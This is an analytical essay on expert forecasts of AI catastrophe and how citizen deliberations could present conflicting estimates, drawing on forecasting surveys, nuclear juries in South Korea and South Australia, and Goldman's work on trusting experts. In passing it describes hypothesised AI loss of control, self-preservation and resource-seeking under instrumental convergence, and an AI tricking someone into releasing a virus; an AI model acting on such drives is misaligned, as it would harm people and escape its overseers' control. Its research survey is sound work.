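The Delphi study and the newer expert panel define catastrophe very differently, so the Delphi study's far more alarming results are not directly comparable with the panel's. The panel's median member gave AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. The Delphi threshold is a million deaths, while the panel's is a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million. The Delphi study would also count a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent across types of harm and that small changes to it could move a risk across the 10% line. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together.

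The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results under different assumptions about how fast AI improves. These include slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

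Two people can accept the panel's risk figures for 2100, 10% under rapid AI progress and 2% under slow progress, and still disagree about the overall risk. If we consider only these two scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. Someone who gives it a 75% chance should say 8%. A briefing that quoted only the 10% would hide the assumption of rapid progress. Even professional forecasters can misreport views on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after readers noticed that it had misreported one question. The question had asked panellists to predict one another's judgements of AI progress, which is different from asking how likely each level of progress is.

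The panel's superforecasters were sometimes more worried than its experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Some panellists wrote that such disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The February 2026 figures come from people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Most of them had presumably concluded that the risks deserved their attention, so a high median is no surprise. Their disagreement is more interesting, with individual estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. Some of it was about what the terms meant. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another said that an outcome wouldn't count as disempowerment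 if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

Individual researchers have also estimated the risk, often in a sentence or two on social media or television. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but its summary gives the period as "this decade", which would shorten it by more than half. The same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within ten years "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher,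 gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

The figure 10% comes up repeatedly in this debate, but it doesn't reflect a consensus, because the estimates are for different outcomes and time frames. Hinton gives 10% for extinction within a decade. The median AI researcher gives it for extinction or disempowerment at any time, and the median panellist gives it for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid.

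Experts disagree about policy too. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of AI researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The change may reflect a large shift in opinion over two years, or it may reflect the surveys' different questions and possibly different respondents.

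### What the experts disagree about

One explanation is that some experts haven't come across the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

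The least worried experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gain resources, since both help it achieve that goal. Field suggests that ignorance of such concepts may lead people to underestimate the risk. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Lack of exposure also can't explain why sceptics in the adversarial collaboration stayed sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

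*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests, from what experts say in public, that they have different theories of how AI will develop. The researchers used language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They formed more than 9,000 pairs, each with an optimistic argument about existential risk and a pessimistic one from another speaker, and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were resolved. They compared how often each type of premise appeared with how often it was the source of a root disagreement.

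| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Podcast guests spend a lot of time on facts about today's AI but seldom disagree about them. They disagree mostly about what will happen and what will cause it. Values play a smaller part, although people often leave their values unstated and the models had to infer many of them. Definitions make up the rest. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the extracted arguments probably match what the speakers said, but this doesn't show that the models sorted the disagreements correctly.

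Koçak and colleagues directly compare the arguments of Yampolskiy and LeCun, who both appeared on the podcast. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can currently do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He thinks protective AI systems will block harmful ones, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and argues that controlling them forever would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. In most fields people can learn from a failure and try again, but he thinks a failure to control AI could leave no chance to do so.

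Participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about similar things: how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. Moderate disagreements on each point can produce a very large one about the probability of extinction. Suppose two experts both think there is a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Extinction would then also require the AI to have dangerous goals, society to fail to stop it, and the AI to be able to kill everyone. One expert gives each of these conditions a 65% chance, assuming the earlier ones have been met, while the other gives each a 10% chance. The first expert's estimate of the chance of extinction is then about 25%, and the second's is 0.09%.

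First expert: 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 25%

Second expert: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09%

Their answers to each question differ by a factor of 6.5, and their final estimates differ by a factor of about 275. A citizen who heard only the final estimates might conclude that one of them is a crank, even if both gave sensible-sounding answers to each question.

Informed people disagree about steps in the case for AI catastrophe, such as whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a plan would probably fail, because one mistake in the sequence, temperature or timing can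 ruin the process.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals, after humans arrived. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to predictions of doom, arguing that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection also applies to reassuring predictions about 2100, which nobody can check in time either. The 2030 cruxes were an attempt to find testable questions, but they bore only weakly on either side's estimate.

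### Whether past accuracy shows whom to believe

Short-run accuracy gives citizens little reason to trust the long-run forecasts of superforecasters over those of domain experts, or the reverse. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The two groups had been almost equally accurate on them, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risk.

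However, both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
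| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but its weight is probably closer to that of one question than of four. The questions are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence.

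The experts' advantage may also have come from expecting rapid change in technology generally, which helped their forecasts on AI but hurt them on climate. They predicted that by 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

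The AI results should still count as some evidence. Experts on the institute's panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, so a person whose low estimate depended on slow progress has reason to raise it. A sceptic whose low estimate rests on society's ability to respond, or on the difficulty of killing everyone, has much less reason to raise it because of a gold medal in mathematics.

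More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

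## How a balanced briefing is built from opposed experts

Of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, a quarter put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. A deliberative poll on the subject would have to present that disagreement in a booklet and a few hours of testimony. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues note in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020) that research suggests the information participants receive influences their opinions more than anything else in a mini-public.

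### Advisers, arguments and witnesses

Organisers usually start by appointing an advisory group, sometimes called an oversight panel, stewarding board or steering group. Roberts and colleagues recommend that its members hold a range of positions, because the group sets the scope of the evidence and suggests people who could present it. The organisers or the rival camps then draft arguments for and against each proposal, and people from both sides check them. Opponents have the strongest motive to find mistakes. But each side also needs to check its own case, since an opponent has no reason to complain if that case is weak.

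Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, which met in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 and had 47 jurors in all. The stewarding board drew up a list of possible witnesses. Each jury heard five of them, one giving neutral background, two in favour of wind farms and two opposed. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, took questions, and later answered the remaining ones by email. Under the board's supervision, the organisers also compiled a handbook from published sources.

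The organisers planned a balanced panel but struggled to fill it. They approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a board member who stepped in because they could find nobody else. Most of those who declined were too busy. None of the invited women could attend, so the jurors heard only men. Witnesses received expenses but no fee, which probably favours people who feel strongly enough to give up a Saturday. A panel on AI catastrophe could be lopsided even if equal numbers of worried and unworried experts were invited, because experts who find the idea silly have less reason to come.

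Jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and the other witnesses questioned his neutrality, and one complaint was that nobody cross-examined him. An introductory talk on AI would invite the same suspicion, because a speaker who presented AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent with its own goals would be taking a side in the main division that Severin Field found among AI experts.

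In interviews, the wind farm witnesses all thought their own evidence was sound and their opponents' was not, so organisers can't treat an expert's objection as proof of an error. Three suggested the organisers should have screened the evidence in advance, yet none had sent in slides when asked. All the witnesses also disliked the two-sided debate format, mostly because they thought the subject had more than two sides.

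### Three meanings of balance

"Balance" can mean equal time for each side, time in proportion to expert opinion, or coverage of every serious argument. An organiser with eight places for witnesses on the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe would fill them differently under each definition.

| Meaning of balance | Who gets the eight places |
|---|---|
| Equal time for each side | Four experts who see almost no risk and four who are very worried |
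| Time in proportion to expert opinion | Two experts who give 1% or less, two who give 25% or more, and four in between |
| Coverage of every serious argument | Two experts with opposite answers to each of four questions: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how well society will respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone |

Equal time is the easiest rule to explain and check, but it gives a tiny minority as much time as an overwhelming majority. This is less of a problem for AI than it would be for whether smoking causes cancer, since the two extremes among AI researchers are about equally numerous. But an equal-time panel leaves out the half of researchers who fall between them, so participants could conclude that every expert holds one of the two extreme views.

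A proportional panel would correct that impression. But the organiser needs a survey to work out the proportions, and only about a tenth of the AI researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied. The number of experts who hold a view is also a poor measure of how strong the case for it is. If a hundred researchers all took their estimate from the same few papers, their agreement would add little evidence beyond those papers.

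Participants learn most about why experts disagree from the panel that covers every argument. Its four questions are the ones that divided sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. But participants couldn't tell from this panel whether a view was held by half the field or by one expert, and somebody has to decide which arguments are serious. Heidy Khlaaf's objection that nobody can falsify predictions of doom doesn't answer any of the four questions, so an organiser who kept strictly to them would have to leave her out.

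The format can change participants' answers even when the experts stay the same. In the earlier example, two experts agreed on a 90% chance of powerful AI but gave each of three further conditions a 65% and a 10% chance respectively, so they put extinction at 25% and 0.09%. A participant who hears only the final estimates and splits the difference will say about 12%. A participant who hears the experts debate each condition, and splits the difference every time, will give each one 37.5% and arrive at a much lower figure:

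0.9 × 0.375 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 4.7%

Both participants heard the same two people and gave them equal weight. (Many people wouldn't split the difference between conflicting experts, but other ways of combining estimates can produce similar gaps.)

All three meanings also depend on who counts as an expert. Lightbody and Roberts (2019), in *Experts*, include defining expertise among the challenges that organisers face. Under the proportional rule, the definition can decide how many sceptics get a place. If experts are people who publish at leading AI venues, two of the eight places go to sceptics, here meaning people who put the risk at 1% or less. If they are people who work on existential risk, like the survey respondents at the Summit on Existential Security in 2026, sceptics get no places, because no respondent gave less than 5%. If they are superforecasters, sceptics get at least four places,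 because the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The comparison is rough because these groups were answering different questions, but an organiser could still apply the rule scrupulously and give sceptics no places or at least half of them.

A sensible compromise would be to choose witnesses who cover the arguments, and to print in the booklet how estimates vary within each group of experts. Participants would then not have to guess from the witnesses what experts think overall.

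### South Korea lets the two camps write the briefing

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, took office in 2017 with a policy of phasing out nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already about 30% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. Work stopped in July while a state committee organised a public deliberation, and Aju Daily reports that Moon promised to respect its recommendation. The committee interviewed 20,006 people by phone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. It also brought together a stratified random sample of citizens, 471 of whom voted at the end.

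The briefing book set out each camp's claims and the grounds for them. The camps agreed on principles for the book on 8 September, according to 신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단's *시민행동 측은 국민을 대표하는 시민참여단에 대한 예의를 지키고* (2017), a statement by the delegation that wanted construction to resume. If the camps could not settle a dispute over a claim, the book would print the objection as a footnote. The rule is attractive when experts disagree, because neither side can delete the other's argument and readers can see where the dispute lies.

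한국원자력학회 (2017), the Korean Nuclear Society, complained on 28 September, the day the committee published the book. It said that the pro-construction camp had accepted all its opponents' objections or allowed them as footnotes, but that the opponents had accepted only two of the pro-construction camp's 19 objections and allowed five as footnotes. According to the society, this left 12 false claims presented as facts. This is one camp's count, and the Scottish witnesses' opinions of one another suggest that the other camp might well have defended all 12. But if the count is right, nearly two-thirds of the pro-construction camp's objections never reached the participants, although the rule existed to show them such disputes. The participants had three weeks, including a national holiday, to study the book.

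Joint drafting also lets either camp threaten to wreck the event. On 15 September, the day before the participants' orientation, the anti-construction camp alleged that the process had become unfair and said it might leave. Five days later the committee met one of the camp's demands by asking the government to stop publicly funded research institutes and the state nuclear operator from helping the pro-construction side. The pro-construction delegation protested that the government was still promoting its own policy of phasing out nuclear power.

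Both camps were partly right. The institutes and the operator employed people who knew a lot about reactors, but their help gave one camp the support of publicly funded organisations. A deliberation on AI would face the same difficulty with employees of the leading AI companies. They know the most about the newest systems, but many of them would lose money if the public decided to stop development.

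The participants met for a final weekend on 13–15 October, after which 59.5% voted to complete the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. The 19-point gap was well outside the margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. The committee surveyed participants repeatedly during the process, and its chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, said their support for construction had grown steadily. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes him as saying that many people in their 20s and 30s in particular had changed their views. Participants often gave the stability of the power supply as their reason.

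In the final survey, 59.5% of participants wanted to finish these reactors, but a majority, 53.2%, wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power. Another 35.5% wanted no change and only 9.7% wanted more. The two majorities add up to 112.7%, so at least one participant in eight must have wanted both to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power overall. Neither camp had campaigned for that combination, so it is a good sign that many participants weighed the arguments and did not simply pick a side.

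The last speaker may also have had an advantage. In the final survey, participants called on the government to look after the health and relocation of people living near the reactors. This had not been a major issue earlier, but the anti-construction camp had raised it in its closing presentation. Participants may have given too much weight to the last thing they heard, or they may have thought it was a good point.

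The pro-construction delegation welcomed the result but still expressed regret over unverified data, restrictions on expert participation and shifting rules. These complaints deserve somewhat more weight than usual because they came from the winning side, and it is often the losing side that complains about the process.

### South Australia lets jurors choose the witnesses

In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a citizens' jury of 328 people under what circumstances, if any, the state could store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries. A royal commission had already investigated the idea and proposed taking it further. A smaller jury of about 50 people then read the commission's report and picked out the issues for public discussion. The larger jury, which included some members of the smaller one, considered the question over three weekends in October and November.

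In the citizens' jury described in *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (Manning, 2016), the jurors chose most of their own witnesses. A reference group of 12 organisations proposed 160 names, and jurors took home a booklet of short biographies after the first day. Late on the second day, jurors added 40 more names to a wall, without biographies. Each juror then received five red stickers to place beside the names of the people they wanted to hear, and some put all five on one name.

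A small group can easily exploit this method. The 328 jurors had 1,640 stickers for 200 names, an average of about eight per name. Sixteen jurors acting together, about 5% of the jury, could have given five names 16 stickers each, twice the average, before anybody else voted. Manning, a political scientist who testified to the jury, had heard that opponents of the dump did something like this, though he offers no direct proof. He wanted the state to investigate the proposal further, so he was not neutral.

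After the vote, democracyCo, the company running the event, added three witnesses. Its chief executive, Emma Lawson, said jurors had earlier written down what they wanted to learn, and their chosen witnesses left gaps on financial modelling, regulation and the health effects of radiation. Some jurors suspected another motive. InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) quotes one who felt "a little bit manipulated" and thought the organisers were adding pro-nuclear speakers to even up the numbers. He said this would have been more acceptable if they had said beforehand that they might do it.

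Manning thought the additions had done far too little. By his account, the economist Mike Young, who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on economic modelling, had 12 minutes to explain the concept and its economics, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100 minutes over the day. One of the critics spoke directly after Young, who had no chance to reply. Manning also objected that none of the four critics on the economics panel specialised in the nuclear fuel cycle, and that the witness democracyCo added to explain the modelling was not an economist. Jurors who had voted for the critics presumably thought general economic expertise was enough to judge a business plan.

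Many jurors distrusted the government before they heard any witnesses. In *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson blames this partly on publicity that seemed designed to sell the dump. Jurors showed the leaflets to facilitators as evidence that the government had already made up its mind. Carson is research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the jury, so her criticism of the government may be partly a defence of her own organisation. But she also criticises the briefing. On the first day, speakers explained how the royal commission had worked, when jurors wanted to know about the proposed dump itself, a stadium-sized concrete bunker several hundred metres underground. As a result, jurors knew less than the organisers had expected when they chose their questions and then their witnesses.

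Later some jurors put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no. The foundation recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated by this group. The official advisory board reported further concerns about jurors pressuring others who were writing a minority report. According to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016), the board also criticised the jury's size and how the organisers had handled witness selection.

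Two-thirds of the jury rejected the proposal, mainly because they found the economic case unconvincing and saw no clear consent from Aboriginal people. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* contrasts this with a poll of 4,016 people in which 42.2% supported further investigation and 36.8% opposed it. According to the outlet, which covers the nuclear industry, the jury's minority argued in its report that too many opponents had joined because the organisers announced the question before asking for volunteers. Carson disagrees and says that about 5% of recruits held strong views, roughly the same as in the wider community.

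The gap between the jury and the poll doesn't settle that argument. It could reflect who volunteered, which witnesses they heard, pressure from other jurors, or a fair judgement that the economics were weak. The questions also differed, and a person can support investigating a dump further without being ready to accept one.

### Does whoever controls the briefing control the result?

Critics of mini-publics often argue that organisers can steer the result by choosing what participants read and whom they hear. Roberts and colleagues accept that mini-publics are highly susceptible to manipulation if organisers handle witnesses and evidence badly. But sponsors do not always get the verdict they want. The South Korean participants voted to finish reactors that the president's policy would have scrapped. In South Australia, critics had predicted that the jury would manufacture consent for the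 dump, but the jury voted against it.

These verdicts don't show that the briefings were fair, because people other than the sponsor can also tilt a briefing. If Manning is right, opponents of the dump tilted one by organising better than anyone else present.

An experiment in Finland gives more direct evidence of how much experts sway participants. In March 2021, 70 people discussed COVID-19 restrictions online over a weekend. Half questioned two health experts on the first day and a lawyer and a social scientist on the second, and the other half heard the two pairs in reverse order. The health experts put more emphasis on controlling the disease, and the other two on basic rights and the harm restrictions cause. After the first day, people who had heard the health experts were more inclined to favour binding rules over recommendations. The shift reversed after they heard the other pair,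 and by the end the order of the hearings made no clear difference.

With only 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. By the standard error formula given earlier, the groups would have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. The result is still encouraging for organisers who worry about which side speaks first, but less encouraging about leaving one side out. Participants corrected for a one-sided hearing only after they heard the other side, so if the event had ended on Saturday, those who had heard only health experts would have gone home with a different view of binding rules.

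Organisers can prevent omissions in three main ways: joint drafting, letting participants choose witnesses, and publishing the materials. Joint drafting did this fairly well in South Korea, since each camp could ensure its main arguments reached every participant. It was much worse at settling disputes about facts, because the committee apparently relied on each camp to accept the other's corrections. An independent fact-checker with the power to insert footnotes would have helped. On AI, a fact-checker could settle fewer of the important disputes. Koçak and colleagues traced only 19% of root disagreements about existential risk to current facts, and about two-thirds to forecasts and claims about cause and effect.

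Many researchers support the second remedy. Roberts and colleagues rank five ways to select witnesses. The least preferable is for the body that commissioned the event to recommend them, and the most preferable is for participants to identify them. They also warn that people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may choose witnesses who support what they already think. South Australia ran into both problems. The more useful part of its procedure came earlier, when jurors wrote down what they wanted to know. Participants are well placed to choose the questions, and an advisory group with members from both sides could then find opposing experts to answer each one. If the organisers explained this at the start, jurors would have less reason to feel manipulated when a new witness appeared.

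Publication allowed outside criticism in both countries. Manning could transcribe a video of the economics panel, and the Korean Nuclear Society could compare the published book with its own list of objections. But Manning's article appeared after the jury had voted, and the book was already on its way to participants. Organisers should publish a draft early enough to change it. They should also publish their reasons for choosing each expert. Roberts (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers identify and select experts, or the people who oversee them.

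Critics will dispute some choices in even a careful draft, so organisers could test how much those choices matter. With hindsight, Carson would have split the South Australian jury into seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, let each hear different witnesses, and brought them together at the end. She proposed this mainly to improve discussion. If organisers also assigned people to the juries at random and surveyed them before the final meeting, they could see whether different panels had led to different conclusions. In a poll on AI catastrophe, one jury could hear the equal-time panel, another the proportional panel and a third the panel that covers every argument. The choice of panel would seem to matter little if the juries' median estimates were 4%, 5% and 6%, but if they were 2%, 10% and 25%, nobody could honestly present any one of them as the public's informed opinion.

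## How lay people combine conflicting expert estimates

A participant who has heard a fair panel still has to turn the experts' estimates into her own answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and the novice has either no opinions on the subject or too little confidence in them to test the experts with them. Goldman asks whether she can have good reason to trust one more than the other while remaining a novice.

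In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman cautiously argues that a layperson can have good reason to trust one expert over another when they disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and reputation, their interests, and their track records. All five are less helpful than usual on AI catastrophe.

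### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Only specialists can judge many of the statements in an expert's argument, which Goldman calls esoteric. A novice can't assess such an argument directly, but she can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. (Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much poorer sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too.)

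Both sides in a debate about AI will probably be able to answer each other's arguments. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried experts could each summarise the other side's case well. Experts also leave a lot unsaid. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions they extracted from podcast interviews relied on at least one unstated premise, and that speakers left out about a third of their causal premises. Participants can't tell whether anyone has rebutted a premise that nobody mentioned, so moderators could usefully ask each expert what they are taking for granted.

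The number of experts on each side is good evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman shows why with Bayes' theorem. Let *H* be a disputed claim, such as that people will lose control of advanced AI, and suppose experts X and Y both believe it. Then

odds after hearing both = odds before × P(X believes *H* if true) / P(X believes *H* if false) × P(Y agrees with X if *H* is true) / P(Y agrees with X if *H* is false)

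Suppose the novice starts at even odds, and X would believe *H* 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. Learning that X believes *H* doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If Y is equally reliable and worked separately, her agreement doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, her agreement leaves the probability at 67%, as would agreement from a hundred more followers like her.

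Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that an expert's followers can add evidence for the expert's view, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. If Y is good at picking reliable experts, for example, her decision to follow X is evidence that X is reliable.

Experts within each camp of the AI debate may share influences. People in the effective altruism movement recommended many of the worried experts in the adversarial collaboration, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who may have picked up similar habits of reasoning. A novice can't tell how much to discount either group. The two extremes are also about equally common among AI researchers, so counting experts doesn't favour either side. Goldman thinks a novice usually can't let a small majority decide, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent.

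Credentials would help participants exclude cranks, but not choose between the main disputants. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. LeCun considers the risk effectively zero, while Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate". They won the prize for work on neural networks, but the risk also depends on how governments would react and how hard it is to kill everyone.

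Experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. If only one of two experts has something to gain, the novice should trust the other more, but in disputes about AI both often have something to gain. An employee of an AI company might play down a danger that could bring regulation, or play it up to advertise how powerful the company's products are. A safety researcher's funding depends on other people taking the danger seriously, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract money.

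Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only specialists can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can recognise the ability of an expert who keeps getting such predictions right. The AI forecasts that people can already check, on things like test scores, give them little reason to trust either camp's forecasts of extinction over the other's, and the extinction forecasts themselves can't be checked early enough to serve as a track record.

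### Suspending judgement until experts agree

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. They need to check whether a person has relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to other experts' criticism. A layperson can often check the last of these without understanding the science. If a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils linking land mammals to whales, and her opponent just repeats that no transitional fossils exist, anyone can see that he hasn't answered her.

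Anderson's test case is climate change. A simple web search turns up a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Nearly all the trustworthy experts agree, so the layperson doesn't have to choose between them.

If she did the same with AI catastrophe, she would exclude some people who ignore their critics and be left with a group that still disagreed enormously. Anderson advises, "Before a consensus, the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment." *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* takes a similar view of disputes between epidemiologists. It calls having laypeople adjudicate such a dispute themselves the "least palatable" option, partly because people tend to think they understand mechanisms much better than they do. A weekend of clear explanations about AI could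 lead people to overestimate their understanding even more.

I don't think this is a decisive objection to asking citizens for a probability of catastrophe, because they can give one without taking a side.

A participant who can't tell which expert is right can express her doubt by giving a figure between theirs. She can also accept what the two camps agree on and keep an open mind about the rest. Both camps, for example, gave a roughly 90% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. But where the experts disagree, she still has to decide where to put her own figure between their estimates.

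### Why no average is neutral

Take the median estimates of extinction from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from domain experts. The simple average is

(0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% is about 1 to 32.3. Multiplying 262 by 32.3 and taking the square root gives 92, so the combined odds are 1 to 92, a probability of about 1.07%. (Statisticians use odds because the geometric means of the probabilities themselves don't add up. They come to 1.07% for extinction and 98.3% for survival, which leaves 0.6% unaccounted for.)

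The simple average is correct if the participant thinks one of the two figures is right but has no idea which. For her, there is then a 50% chance that the risk is 0.38% and a 50% chance that it is 3%, so the overall risk is 1.69%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and that each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

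The geometric mean also has a technical advantage: the result is the same whether a participant combines the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. If a discovery multiplied everyone's odds of extinction by ten, she would get 9.8% either way. With a simple average, she would get 14.7% if she combined the estimates first and 13.6% if she updated them first.

Each rule favours one side, however. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the simple average would have fallen only from 1.69% to 1.5%, so the sceptics' degree of confidence barely affects it. The geometric mean of the odds would have fallen from 1.07% to less than 0.02%, and a single estimate of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the other estimates were. This matters for a figure like LeCun's "effectively zero". Combined with Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, it gives a geometric mean of 9%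 if LeCun means one in ten thousand and 1% if he means one in a million. The simple average is about 50% in both cases.

Averaging the estimates in any way may also be a mistake. Suppose both groups started from the same probability and then studied entirely separate evidence. The participant should count both sets of evidence in full by multiplying the two groups' odds and dividing by the odds they started from. If both groups started at 10%, the evidence lowered both estimates, so the combined figure should be lower than either. The combined figure should be higher than either if they started at 0.1%, because the evidence then raised both estimates.

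| How the participant combines 0.38% and 3% | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.07% |
| Separate evidence, both groups started at 10% | 0.11% |
| Separate evidence, both groups started at 0.1% | 10.5% |

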